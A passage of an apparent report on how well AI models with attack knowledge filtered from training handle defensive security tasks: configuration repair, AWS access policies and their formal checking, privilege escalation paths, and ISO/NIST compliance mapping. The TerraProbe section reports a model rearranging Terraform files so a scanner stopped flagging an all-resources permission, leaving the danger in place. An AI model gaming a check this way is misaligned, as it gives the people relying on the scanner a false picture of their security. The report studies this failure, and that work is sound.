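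Ghorab, Abdel Latif and Saied (2026), in *Kubernetes Misconfigurations in the Wild*, provide more direct evidence about what a model needs to know. Kubernetes is a system for running applications across many machines, and its users describe the setup they want in configuration files. The researchers took 10,000 of these files, containing 13,495 distinct misconfigurations, and asked models to repair them with increasing amounts of help. A repair counted as a success if the file was valid and three scanners no longer found a problem. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best:

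| Help given to GPT-5.4 | Repaired | Invalid output |
|---|---|---|
| The file alone | 44% | 30% |
| The file and the type of problem | 90% | 2% |
| The file, the type and a description | 91% | 2% |
| All of these, plus a tool that corrects the file's structure | 99% | 0.2% |

The type of problem was a short label, such as one for a file that did not enforce encrypted connections. Such a label is level 1 knowledge at most, and a scanner supplies it automatically. The label raised the success rate by 46 points, while a description of the problem and its risks added less than one point.

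This doesn't prove that knowledge of attacks is useless for the task. GPT-5.4's training may already have covered the risks well enough to make the description redundant. Many of the misconfigurations, such as a missing limit on a program's memory use, also had little to do with attackers. Still, the model's main difficulties were identifying which problem to fix and writing a valid file.

Naming the problem doesn't always help, though. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) tested three models on 50 faulty files for Terraform, a tool that creates cloud servers, networks and storage from written descriptions. The models succeeded 44% to 50% of the time when given a general request to fix the file, but only 32% to 42% when Chauhan named the broken rule and required a structured answer. Chauhan thinks the answer format caused some errors, and that the models focused so closely on one part of the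 file that they missed the same problem elsewhere. On Kubernetes files, which are simpler, the same change raised the weakest model's success rate from 45% to 95%.

Feedback helped more consistently. When Chauhan returned the scanner's output after a failed attempt and allowed two retries, success on the Terraform files rose to between 68% and 92%. The output listed the rules the file still broke but did not show the models how to attack anything.

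### Errors from missing product knowledge

The models in these studies are weaker than the best ones available now, so their errors are more informative than their success rates. Most of the errors look like gaps in product knowledge. In one of Chauhan's examples, a file lacked a line to encrypt a server's disk. Instead of adding it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned off the server's public internet address. This looked like a security improvement but left the disk unencrypted. The model added the right line after feedback from the scanner.

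With feedback, Chauhan's models fixed 97% of cases of missing encryption, which usually take one added line to fix, but only 47% of insecure defaults. Chauhan attributes the harder cases to files that describe several resources and to rules specific to one cloud provider. Other errors came from changing too much. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026) covers 5,968 sequences of repeated Terraform repairs, in which the steps that introduced new security problems involved 2.6 times as much rewriting as the other steps.

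Some failures look more like a lack of security knowledge. *TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) tested whether three older models could repair Terraform files in a way that removed the danger as well as the scanner's warning. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the warning in 83% of its 96 repairs. But in 10 of the 14 real-world cases that people could examine closely, its repair left the danger in place. Nine of those 10 involved a permission covering every resource in an account, and the model had rearranged the file so that the scanner no longer detected it. The other two models also cleared warnings without removing the danger, at similar rates.

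The finding is fragile because it rests on few cases and mostly on one scanner rule. When Alsaid and colleagues added supporting setup to examine more of the real-world files, they judged 31 cases and found no repairs of this kind.

Avoiding the mistake also required no knowledge of how an attack works, only knowledge of the rule's purpose, which is to enforce least privilege. That is level 1 knowledge at most, and the researchers' prompts left it out. The training data for all three models presumably included plenty of material about attacks, but that didn't prevent the error.

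A lack of attack knowledge would probably lead to different errors. For example, a model might approve a risky feature without recognizing how someone could abuse it. Scanners are poor at catching such errors because they only check for dangers their developers anticipated. Their results also vary widely. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) found that Terraform files written by Claude Opus 4 had a pass rate of 92.5% with one scanner and 23.1% with another. *Compared to What?* (2026) adds that a count of a model's faults means little unless people's work has gone through the same scanner. The studies therefore support using models to apply a baseline, but they are weak evidence about decisions the baseline doesn't cover.

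### Exceptions that depend on the attacker

Some exceptions require a judgement about what an attacker could do. The CIS entry in Tenable's *5.2.7 Ensure SSH MaxAuthTries is set to 4 or less* limits login attempts per SSH connection. The default is six and CIS recommends four, but it also tells administrators to follow their site's policy. Suppose some of the firm's engineers have many SSH keys, which are files that replace passwords. SSH tries the keys one after another and counts each as an attempt, so these engineers reach the limit before SSH tries the right key. The administrator then has to decide whether raising the limit to ten would help an attacker too much.

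As with the cap on failed logins, the answer depends on how password guessing works. The limit applies to each connection, so an attacker who reaches it can connect again. A limit of ten is harmless if the server accepts only keys, because guessing passwords is then pointless. If it accepts passwords, she should check what else slows down repeated guesses. This is level 2 reasoning, so a model trained with a wide filter might only repeat that CIS recommends four.

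Another example is the strict profile's rule that a system should shut down when its audit logs are full. Choosing between an outage and a gap in the records is a business decision. But an attacker might fill the logs on purpose, either to cause the outage or, if the firm has turned the rule off, to act without leaving a record. An administrator who doesn't think of this may make the wrong exception.

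She can send such questions to a specialist or refuse the exception. Either is fine if the questions are rare. If one comes up with every new application, the specialist becomes a bottleneck and refusals stop people from working.

### Systems without a baseline

*Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* (2026) lists products that have a CIS Benchmark, most of them mainstream, including Debian Linux, Microsoft Office, MongoDB and Cisco equipment. A booking application that a firm wrote for itself has no baseline, but the administrator can still harden the server and database it runs on. General rules also cover part of the application. She can remove unused features, change default passwords, encrypt connections and keep the administration page off the public internet, all at level 0 or 1.

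A model can also study what the application normally does and propose blocking everything else. *KubeGuard* (2025) describes a related approach for Kubernetes that uses configuration files and logs from running systems. This requires knowledge of the application more than of attacks, but the model may propose blocking a legitimate task if it is too rare to appear in the logs, such as closing the accounts at the end of the year.

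The method is weakest when a feature is both necessary and dangerous. For example, an application might let customers add a photograph by entering its web address, which the server then fetches. A customer could instead enter the address of a page inside the company's own network, and the server would fetch that. Because the feature works as intended, nothing in the logs would look wrong until someone misused it. Someone has to foresee this misuse to restrict which addresses the server may visit, and that takes level 2 knowledge. For a mainstream product, the baseline might already include this restriction.

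### Hardening during an intrusion

Baselines are also little help once an intruder is on the machine. Suppose an alert shows that someone has logged in to the booking server as root. If the administrator blocks root logins and restarts SSH, the intruder's existing session will normally stay open. The intruder can then reverse the change, create another account or tamper with the tools the administrator uses to check her work.

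Responders to the break-in must decide whether to disconnect the server at once or first find out which other machines the intruder controls. They may need to copy the server's memory before a restart erases evidence. These decisions take level 2 knowledge of how intruders keep their access, and sometimes level 3 knowledge of the intruder's tools. An attack-free model could still write the commands once a specialist had chosen the steps. It could also help the administrator build a replacement server from a clean copy and harden it against the usual baseline.

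## Access control: writing permissions for a cloud service

A configuration baseline can tell an administrator how to set up a storage service, but it can't tell her which of her firm's programs should be able to read which files. She has to decide that herself and express it in a form the service can enforce. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, that form is an access policy, a machine-readable list of rules. (Firms also have written access policies for staff, which are a different thing.)

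Suppose the firm's booking application keeps customer records in a cloud store called "bookings". The firm wants a program to copy them every night to a second store called "backups".

### From a sentence to a policy

An AWS policy is a list of statements. As Backes, Bolignano and colleagues explain in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, each statement allows or denies requests and specifies who it applies to, which actions and resources it covers, and sometimes further conditions. AWS denies every request by default. An "allow" statement can override the default, and a "deny" statement overrides any "allow", whatever their order.

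The administrator therefore has to turn "back up the bookings every night" into those parts. She starts by creating a role for the program. In role-based access control, permissions belong to a role, such as "receptionist" or "backup program", and any person or program that has the role gets them. If the firm replaces the program, the new one can take over the role.

The program has to list the files in the bookings store, read them, and write copies to the backups store. Under least privilege it gets no other permissions, so it can't delete old backups. Somebody has to delete them eventually, but she can give that job to another role. This is separation of duties, dividing a sensitive job so that no single person or program can do all of it. She may know that ransomware gangs try to destroy backups, which is level 1 knowledge, but she would make the same decision if she were only worried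 about an ordinary bug.

Finally, she adds a condition that requests must come from the firm's private network, so that a stolen credential is useless elsewhere. Her first draft, in simplified notation, looks like this:

```
allow  s3:ListBucket  on  bookings     from the firm's network
allow  s3:GetObject   on  bookings/*   from the firm's network
allow  s3:*           on  backups/*    from the firm's network
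```

S3 is AWS's storage service, and the star matches any text. The last line is too broad, because `s3:*` also covers deleting backups and changing who can read them. The program only needs to write:

```
allow  s3:PutObject   on  backups/*    from the firm's network
```

Writing a file in S3 replaces any existing file with the same name, so a faulty program could still ruin an old backup unless the store keeps earlier versions. The backups will also stop if the program's requests reach S3 without network information, because the network condition then fails. She needs to know S3 well to foresee either problem, but she doesn't need to know anything about attacks.

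Defining roles becomes tedious when the firm has thirty applications, each with its own pair of stores. Attribute-based access control replaces many rules with one that compares labels. For example, a backup program may read a store if the two have the same project label.

### Narrowing the policy to what the program uses

People write permissions as broad as `s3:*` because they work the first time. *CloudFix* (Hall, Ungaro and Eiers, 2025) describes granting overly broad access and then narrowing it step by step as common but risky.

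Developers often never narrow an application's permissions. Yeboah-Duako and Datta (2026), in *Permissions on the Loose*, compared the permissions of 789 open-source applications on AWS with what their code did. They found that 47.7% of the applications had permissions they didn't need. On average, an application had 418.75 permissions and needed 1.55. A few policies that allow everything can greatly raise such an average, so it is a poor guide to a typical application. In a more ordinary case, the five functions of a task-list application shared one policy with six permissions. Each function needed only one of the six, so the function that listed tasks could also delete them.

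AWS can propose a narrower policy. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the tool reads the activity logs for a chosen period and produces a template containing the permissions that the role used. The tool is less useful for the backup program, which does little besides read and write files. Those actions are S3 "data events", for which the tool doesn't identify individual actions, according to documentation quoted in the AWS forum thread *unable to generate policy with access analyzer*. For such cases, AWS's *Generating a policy based on access activity* describes a template that lists the services the role used and leaves the user to add the actions.

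The administrator, or a model helping her, can fill in the permissions by reading the program's code, which is level 0 work. Yeboah-Duako and Datta automated this with a tool that finds each call to a cloud service and looks up the permission it requires. The code also shows rare tasks that don't appear in the logs, such as a restore the firm has never had to perform.

### Checking a policy with logic

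The administrator can test her policy by trying a few requests, but she can't try all of them. Zelkova, the AWS tool that Backes and colleagues built, covers every possible request by turning the policy into a logical formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.

Leaving out the network condition and the permission to list files, her first draft becomes a formula P about an action *a* and a resource *r*:

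P = (*a* is GetObject and *r* starts with "bookings/") or (*a* is any S3 action and *r* starts with "backups/")

She then states what must never happen, which is that the program deletes a backup:

F = (*a* is DeleteObject and *r* starts with "backups/")

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a formula, looks for an *a* and an *r* that make both P and F true. Here it finds a counterexample, such as DeleteObject on "backups/monday", which shows her what to fix. Once she has replaced `s3:*` with `s3:PutObject`, the solver can prove that no such values exist.

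Zelkova itself runs an equivalent check for whether one policy allows anything that another doesn't. To find forbidden access this way, AWS recommends writing a reference policy that allows everything and then denies the forbidden access. Anything the real policy allows that the reference policy doesn't must then be forbidden. AWS's *check_access_not_granted* is a simpler version that takes the policy and a list of actions or resources the policy shouldn't grant.

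Neither version requires the administrator to describe how an intruder might take over the backup program or why anyone would want to delete a backup, because the check covers every request the policy could allow. She does need a list of forbidden things. Many entries come directly from the needs of the business. The software company Stedi, for example, built its own checker to prove that its employees can't access customer data (Jeon, Conijn and Tcholakov, *How Stedi Uses Automated Reasoning for Access Control Policy Verification*, 2023). Other entries take a little security knowledge. In an example on the AWS security blog, the check rejects a policy because it allows someone to switch off or delete activity logs. Knowing that intruders do this, and that withholding the permission stops them, is level 1 knowledge.

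Someone also has to define everyday words precisely. Zelkova's definition of "public" access, for instance, includes access from more than a set number of internet addresses, according to *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024).

Checking one policy at a time isn't always enough. Suppose the firm keeps its backups in a separate AWS account, so that a mistake in the main account can't destroy them. The backups store then has a policy of its own. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, show how AWS combines the two. Unless some statement denies the request, AWS allows it if

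(the role's policy allows it) and (the store's policy allows the role, or allows the role's whole account).

If the store's policy names only the account, the backup program can still write there, because the account's administrator may pass the access on to the role. A check of the store's policy alone would miss this. Barnett and colleagues built a newer tool that follows this delegation.

A talk for practitioners, *Stop Guessing and Start Proving*, argued that formal guarantees are probably unnecessary for these policies. That seems right for the backup policy, where a search for stars would find the fault. The argument is less convincing when statements interact. In an example from Backes and colleagues, a policy lets everyone read a university course's files and denies the exam answers only to students. Each statement looks reasonable on its own, but together they let any member of the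 public read the answers.

### How well models write access policies

None of the recent experiments on access policies used a model with filtered training data, but they do show where ordinary models go wrong.

One problem is that models lack precision. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked models to explain 587 AWS policies and then rebuild each policy from the explanation alone. A rebuilt policy counted as correct if it allowed exactly the same requests as the original. The best model, Grok 3, succeeded 93.7% of the time, while models that don't reason in writing before answering succeeded 15.4% to 45.8% of the time. The reasoning models were surprisingly bad at the seemingly easier task of predicting whether AWS would allow a given request under a given policy. They were right 59% to 68% of the time, while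 guessing would be right 50% of the time.

Typical errors were small and made the policy too broad. A model asked for access to "project-data/" might grant access to everything that starts with "project-". In the backup case, a model that wrote `bookings*` instead of `bookings/*` would also let the program read a store called "bookings-payroll".

A solver can catch such errors only if it has an exact statement of the intended access, and ordinary requirements are rarely that exact. In *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025), GPT-4 wrote policies from loose descriptions of 47 existing ones. Most of its versions allowed some requests that the originals denied and denied some that the originals allowed. More structured descriptions gave much better results. GPT-4 is now an old model, but any author would have trouble with vague instructions.

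In *AutoCedar*, Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026) tried to settle what the policy should mean before writing it. Their system writes policies in Cedar, an open-source policy language used at AWS. It first breaks the requirements into small statements for a person or another model to approve. From these it calculates which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny. A model then writes the policy, and a solver returns a counterexample whenever the policy violates one of these limits.

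The researchers tested the system on 200 cases with known correct policies. It produced an equivalent policy in 89.0% of them, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. In the other 19 failures, the policy met its target, but the target was wrong. In 17 of those, the target required the policy to allow something it should have denied. These 19 errors therefore came from misreading the requirements. Real documents would probably cause more such errors, because a model wrote the test requirements from exact specifications.

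Often there is no requirements document at all. Mostofa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reparo*, had models work out the intended access for 228 software projects from their code, comments and documentation. Different models wrote test requests from the same material, and the researchers measured how often the policy gave the expected answer:

| Policy language | Agreement with the tests |
|---|---|
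| OpenFGA, which grants access through relationships such as ownership | 98.2–99.6% |
| Cedar | 82.0–86.5% |
| Rego | 76.3–80.2% |

Mostofa and colleagues attribute the differences to complexity. Most of the OpenFGA decisions depended on one condition or none, while over a third of those in the other two languages depended on six or more. Human reviewers judged more than 91% of a sample of the tests correct, but a policy and its tests could still share a mistake because both came from the same material. In a trial on 12 of the Cedar projects, agreement fell from 91.9% to 47.7% when the models worked without the documentation, mainly because they left out rules.

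As with server settings, specific feedback helped a lot. The model fixed 49 of 51 invalid policies when shown the error message, and none when shown three valid policies from other projects. Hall and colleagues found something similar when they asked small open models to repair 282 faulty policies from an AWS forum. Each policy came with a list of requests that it should allow or deny. With ten requests per policy, the best model fully repaired 84.0% of the policies if a solver had pointed out the faulty statements, and 48.2% if not. With fifty requests, that model repaired almost none either way. It dropped conditions, left out "deny" statements and replaced the real user with an invented one. Larger models would presumably handle long lists better.

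Like the scanners' output, this feedback did not describe any attacks. Human performance is also a fairly low standard for comparison. In the user study by Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, people reviewing policy changes got only 39% right on the hardest task, and 93% with a tool that summarised exactly what each policy allowed. Mostofa and colleagues found that 40.6% to 55.7% of the developers' own policies failed validation, although in at least one project the only fault was a missing configuration file.

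### Harmless permissions that add up to more

The strongest argument against leaving this work to an attack-free model is that permissions can be harmless individually but dangerous together. Suppose a junior developer maintains the backup program. She can update its code but can't read customers' bookings, while the program can read them because it has to copy them. Both policies look right, but the developer could change the code so that the program fetches the bookings for her.

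This is privilege escalation, using the permissions one has to gain more. Least privilege doesn't prevent it here, because the developer needs to update the program, and records of use would confirm that. The logical check described above doesn't find it either, because the developer's policy doesn't allow her to read bookings. AWS would deny that request from her but allow it from the backup program. The danger arises only over several steps, each of which AWS is right to allow.

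*TAC* (2023), a paper on detecting such combinations, sorts the ways to gain permissions into five categories:

- requesting them directly from the access control system;
- using one identity to obtain them for another;
- joining a group that already has them;
- running code as an identity that has them;
- taking over such an identity's credentials.

Attribute-based rules can also let people grant access indirectly. If access depends on a project label, anyone with permission to edit that label can grant access, even though editing labels seems like routine maintenance.

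To spot these combinations, the administrator has to know how someone could turn one permission into another, which is level 2 knowledge. She doesn't need the commands an attacker would use, so a model trained with a narrow filter could help her. A model trained with a wide filter might still work out the backup example if she asked about it, because ordinary programming knowledge includes the fact that whoever controls a program's code controls what it does. But it would probably be less likely to point out the danger unprompted, which matters more because she may not know to ask.

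Excess permissions are common. Yeboah-Duako and Datta found that 18.8% of the applications they studied had permissions they didn't need that could enable privilege escalation. These are straightforward to remove because nothing depends on them, but permissions that somebody uses are harder to deal with.

A checker can supply much of the missing knowledge. Specialists write a rule for each known way of gaining permissions, and the checker uses these rules to map which identities in the firm's cloud account can act as others. It then traces the links between them. It would report that the developer can reach the bookings through the backup program. The administrator can break that path without understanding the technique behind it, for example by requiring a second person to approve every change to the program's code. An attack-free model could explain the report and write the new policy.

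However, a checker only finds the combinations that its rules describe. *TAC* lists limited coverage as a weakness of existing tools, and each new cloud service can create combinations that no rule covers yet. *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning*, a paper from Amazon, adds that preventing escalation often means analysing relationships between resources in different services, and that tools that rely on simple patterns miss problems and raise false alarms. General rules also can't cover the firm's own software. If the backup program reads its list of files to copy from a spreadsheet that all staff can edit, then all staff have some control over the program, but the cloud permissions don't show this.

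The checker will also report some access that the firm needs. A tool that installs new versions of every program can act as any of them, so the checker will report a path from it to almost everything. The administrator can't remove the tool's permissions without stopping all updates. She has to decide who may use it, which changes need approval and which of the remaining paths are worth closing. To do that, she needs to understand how someone might misuse those paths.

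## Compliance mapping and policy writing: one company, two standards

The firm with the booking application now has a hardened server and a backup program with few permissions. Suppose a hotel chain will sign a contract only if the firm is certified to ISO/IEC 27001, an international security standard. The firm already follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 (CSF) and would like to reuse that work. The administrator has to find out which existing practices count towards the new standard and write rules for whatever is missing.

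Both documents are control frameworks, which are structured lists of measures or results that an organisation can check itself against. Unlike a technical baseline, they rarely specify individual settings. The CSF lists 106 outcomes, such as keeping an inventory of hardware, under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

The main clauses of ISO/IEC 27001 describe a management system, which is how a company assesses risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects its failings. An annex lists 93 controls, and the company must justify leaving any of them out. An outside auditor then examines the company and can certify it.

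### Three requirements side by side

Many published mappings record only that two requirements are related, so the reader still has to work out how. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024), in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, set out NIST's method for recording the relationship as well. The document is also known as NIST IR 8477. One of its mapping styles uses five relationships from set theory. For a firm moving from the CSF to ISO/IEC 27001, they have these consequences:

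| CSF requirement compared with ISO requirement | Meaning | Evidence still needed for ISO |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Both cover the same things | None |
| Superset | The CSF covers everything ISO does, and more | None |
| Subset | ISO covers everything the CSF does, and more | Evidence for the rest |
| Intersects with (overlapping) | Each covers something the other doesn't | Evidence for the part only ISO covers |
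| No relationship (unrelated) | They have nothing in common | All of it |

The person doing the mapping also records whether she compared the wording, the meaning or the practical results of the two requirements, because the answer can depend on which she compared. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical NIST requirements, one about "users" and the other about "individuals". The requirements only overlap when compared by wording, but they are equal in meaning if both words refer to the same people.

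The administrator starts with three pairs and compares their meanings:

| CSF outcome | ISO control | Relationship |
|---|---|---|
| PR.AA-05: a policy defines access permissions, and the organisation manages, enforces and reviews them, applying least privilege and separation of duties | A.5.18: the organisation grants, reviews, changes and removes access rights according to its access policy | Superset |
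| ID.AM-01: the organisation keeps inventories of its hardware | A.5.9: the organisation keeps an inventory of information and related assets, including their owners | Subset |
| PR.DS-11: the organisation creates, protects, maintains and tests backups of data | A.8.13: the organisation maintains backups of information, software and systems, and tests them regularly under an agreed backup policy | Intersects with |

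Her records of access reviews should therefore satisfy the ISO control on access rights. The hardware inventory alone isn't enough for A.5.9, but the CSF has separate outcomes for inventories of software and data, so the firm may already have most of the rest. It might only need to add each asset's owner.

The two backup requirements overlap, but only the CSF outcome mentions protecting the copies, and only the ISO control mentions software, systems and a backup policy. The firm can meet the shared part with its logs of the nightly copies of customer records and notes from a day when the administrator restored a few of them. It has no written backup policy. It also has no evidence that the booking application or the server's settings are backed up, so if the server failed, the firm might have its customers' records but no program to read them.

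These comparisons are level 0 work. Someone who had never heard of ransomware could see that "software and systems" appears in one requirement and not in the other. The comparisons do take judgement. Scarfone and colleagues say that mapping requirements written in ordinary prose needs human interpretation, and a coworker might argue, for example, that "data" includes software because programs are files too. Settling that argument takes knowledge of how each framework uses the word, and knowing how attackers work wouldn't help.

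### When links are too generous

The administrator can start from existing mappings. NIST's *CSF 2.0* quick-start guide explains how to export the references that link CSF outcomes to other documents. Companies also publish mappings for their customers, such as *ISO27001 2022 mapping to NIST CSF2.0*.

Some of these links are weak. *NIST Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 vs ISO 27001:2022*, a comparison page from the vendor The Art of Service, reports that reviewers rejected 174 of 291 candidate links between the two frameworks. After the review, ISO evidence counted towards 73 of the 106 CSF outcomes. *Cross-Framework Mapping*, an automatically computed page from the same vendor, puts that number at 103. In the direction that matters to the firm, CSF evidence counted towards 59 of the 93 ISO controls. The vendor's figures are weak evidence about the standards, but they show how much a coverage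 percentage can depend on whether anyone checked the links.

Weak links do more damage when software follows them automatically. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, examined two EU-funded compliance platforms for small companies, which they describe as their own tools. When a user answers one question, the platform copies the answer and its evidence to every linked question, including those linked only through other questions. Kekatos and colleagues estimate the number of resulting compliance claims as

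1 + *k* × (*F* − 1),

where *F* is the number of frameworks and *k* is the average number of linked questions in each additional one. With four frameworks and three links in each, one answer supports ten claims. This is an analysis of the platforms' design, and the researchers did not measure how often users make mistakes.

In one example, a company confirms that its risk assessment covers known vulnerabilities. Three links later, the platform records the very different claim that the company's products reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities. Set theory explains the problem. If A is a subset of B and B of C, then A is a subset of C. But if A overlaps with B and B with C, A and C may have nothing in common.

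### From the gap to a policy clause

To close the backup gap, the administrator needs a written rule and then evidence that people follow it. Her first draft is short:

> Backups of important systems shall be tested regularly.

The passive verb leaves out who does the testing, and "important" and "regularly" could mean almost anything. Saha and Shukla (2026), in *AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment*, use a similar example, a policy that requires periodic access reviews without saying who conducts them or how often. They count this as partial coverage. Her second draft is more useful:

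> In the last month of each quarter, the IT manager restores the latest backups of the customer records, booking application and server settings to a separate test server, then opens five bookings to confirm that the system works. The IT manager records the date, result and any faults in the restore log within two working days. In the first week of the next quarter, the operations manager checks the log and reports any missed or failed test to the managing director, who sets a date for repeating it.

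Now an auditor can ask for the log and see whether each quarter has an entry. The clause also separates the person who runs the test from the person who checks that it happened. But the clause doesn't close the gap by itself, because the log is empty until the IT manager completes the first test.

Neither standard sets a quarterly interval. The right interval depends on how often the system changes and how long the firm could manage without its bookings, so without this information, a model's choice is a guess. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) describes the same problem with password settings. If the instructions don't specify how long a password may last, a model might write 90 days in one file and 180 in another.

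More detailed instructions help. Bücheler, Watson and Richards (2026), in *From Regulation to Implementation*, had five models write 800 compliance documents. Half were data protection impact assessments, which the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires for high-risk uses of personal data. The researchers repeated each request 20 times and scored how consistently the same fields appeared, where 1 means every run contained them all. Scores for the impact assessments ranged from 0.43 to 0.92. GPT-4o had the lowest score when it had to choose the sections itself, but scored 0.77 when the prompt listed 21 required items. The models often left out required parts, such as how long the company would keep the data. A checklist can catch such omissions, and writing one takes knowledge of the law.

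### How well models compare policies with a standard

The reverse task is to read a company's existing policies and decide which requirements they meet. Saha and Shukla tested models on this with the policies of two real organisations and 1,007 controls from NIST SP 800-53, a much longer catalogue than the CSF. Two security researchers first labelled each control as fully, partly or not covered. The models were scored by F1, which falls when a model applies a label wrongly or misses a case where it belongs. The best model, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 88.5% for one organisation and 82.3% for the other.

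Changes to the procedure improved the model's scores substantially without requiring it to know more about security. When the model received the policies without a search for relevant passages, it scored 50.5% and 48.5%. Finding the passages first but asking for the label, the gaps and the recommendations all at once raised the scores to about 65%. The best results came from finding the passages, then choosing the label, and only then describing the gaps.

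Most errors by the better models involved partial coverage. The two researchers also found this difficult, and mostly disagreed about whether a policy covered a control fully or only partly. Before they discussed their disagreements, their kappa scores were 0.76 and 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Small models that run on an ordinary computer did worse in a study by Negi, Jain and colleagues (*ReCon*, 2026). Eight open models judged three companies' policies against the 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27002, which explains the controls in ISO/IEC 27001's annex. The best model agreed with certified auditors 80.65% of the time, but always answering "conforms" would have produced 61% agreement, because the auditors found that the policies conformed in 169 of the 279 cases. The best model's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.53.

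In a common error that is especially relevant to filtering, some models presented the ISO requirement as something the company had written. The prompt contained both the requirement and passages from the company's policy. Gemma 3n, for example, reported that a policy covered data masking, which means hiding parts of sensitive records, although the policy didn't mention it. An assessor has to report what the policy contains, even when she knows what a good policy would contain. General security knowledge is no substitute for this, and it may even lead a model to add what the policy leaves out.

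### Invented requirements and citations

A model can also cite a clause that doesn't exist. *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026) reports that models fabricated material in 56.77% of answers to questions about regulatory compliance, compared with 37.59% for factual questions that called for a citation. It explains that compliance questions imply that an official record must exist, which leads models to make one up. The questions were about brands, so the rates may be quite different for control mapping.

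*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a mapping system in which a language model proposes links between standards, and ordinary software rejects a link unless both requirements exist in the system's list and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. This should catch most invented clauses, but it may also reject valid links, since experts disagree about which requirements match. Of the seven links between the CSF and ISO/IEC 27001 that the researchers made themselves, only four matched NIST's exactly, and the other three pointed to different controls in the same ISO family.

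Checking ISO references is harder because ISO charges for its standards. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists corrections to clause numbers for another ISO standard in seven rows of a mapping, and says the ISO/IEC 27001 control numbers could not be checked because the text is paywalled. A model may have learned the standard only from other people's summaries, whether or not its developer filtered out attack material. The firm has to buy the standard anyway, so the administrator can check each clause herself.

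### Ranking risks

ISO/IEC 27001 also requires the firm to assess its risks by estimating how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Some of this is straightforward, because the firm can estimate from its own records how often staff lose laptops or email customer lists to the wrong people.

Ransomware is harder to rank. The administrator can start from published figures on how often it hits similar companies, which takes level 1 knowledge. But the firm's own risk also depends on whether an intruder could get from a receptionist's computer to the booking server and the backups. Working that out takes level 2 knowledge, and the answer could move ransomware from the middle of the list to the top.

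Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, compared models with people on a simpler version of this task. They described a fictional business partner's security in 18 answers, one for each of the CIS Controls. The CIS Controls list security priorities for a whole organisation and are separate from the CIS Benchmarks for individual products. Fifty people and five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, rated the risk in each answer from 0 to 10. Each model rated every answer five times.

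The models gave an average rating of 1.94, and the people gave 3.60. They largely agreed about which answers were more worrying, with a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would mean the two sets of ratings rose and fell together perfectly. Both gave their highest average rating to the partner's software inventory, which covered only about 85% of its software.

Pinto and colleagues' conclusion that models underestimate risk assumes that the human ratings were right. There was no independent correct answer to compare them with, and they varied widely, with an average standard deviation of 2.44 points. Pinto and colleagues call all 50 participants experts, although only 21 worked in information security. The 32 senior staff and specialists gave an average rating of 3.87, compared with 3.12 for the less senior group. ChatGPT's average of 2.92 was not significantly different from the less senior group's.

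The researchers describe the models as consistent across the five runs, but they published only averages, so readers can't see how much the ratings varied. They also didn't measure how often the models' written justifications contained invented citations.

All five models were presumably trained on plenty of text about attacks, yet they gave lower ratings than people did. Uniformly lower ratings would matter little if the firm only wanted to know which problem to fix first, but they would matter more if it had decided to accept any risk rated below 3, because the models' average was below 3 and the people's was above it.

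### Controls that involve an attacker

Some controls mention attacks directly. CSF outcome ID.RA-02 covers receiving threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods. ISO control A.5.7 requires the organisation to collect and analyse it. Comparing the two texts is still level 0 work, and it shows that the firm needs evidence of analysis. Producing that evidence can take level 2 knowledge. For example, if a bulletin describes intruders stealing login sessions from hotel booking systems, someone has to work out whether the firm's application is exposed.

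The last of the CIS Controls calls for penetration tests. A model with level 1 knowledge could draft a rule requiring an outside company to test the booking application every year and the IT manager to fix serious findings within 30 days. Deciding what to test, and whether a finding is serious, takes level 2 knowledge. Running the test takes level 3, but a small firm would normally pay an outside company to do it.

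A mapping can also have attack techniques on one side. *Your ATs to Ts* (2025) links techniques in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue to tasks in a framework for securing the software supply chain. Because such mappings are subjective, the researchers used four methods and looked for agreement. One method follows chains of existing mappings, which connect, for example, the theft of carelessly stored passwords to the use of automated security scanners. Another asks a language model to propose links. Recording that a scanner helps against a technique is level 1 work, but judging whether it would stop the technique is level 2.

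Incident plans are similar. Much of a plan covers who may shut down the booking server, whom to telephone at night and how soon the firm must notify regulators and customers. None of that depends on how the intruder got in. But a plan that has staff coordinate by email will fail if the intruder is reading their email. An attack-free model could include a separate way to communicate if this was standard advice in its training or appeared in a template in the prompt. It would be less likely to identify a weakness specific to the firm, such as a contact list stored only on the server that staff may have to disconnect. A specialist could review the plan once a year, which is much less work than writing it.

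### Does compliance make a company safer?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still object that complying with a standard does not make a company secure. If the paperwork does little to stop intruders, a model that can produce it is not much help to defenders.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites the well-known case of SolarWinds. The software company held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 auditor's report on its controls throughout the period when intruders had compromised its software build system. The certificate was evidence that SolarWinds had a management system, but not that it was secure.

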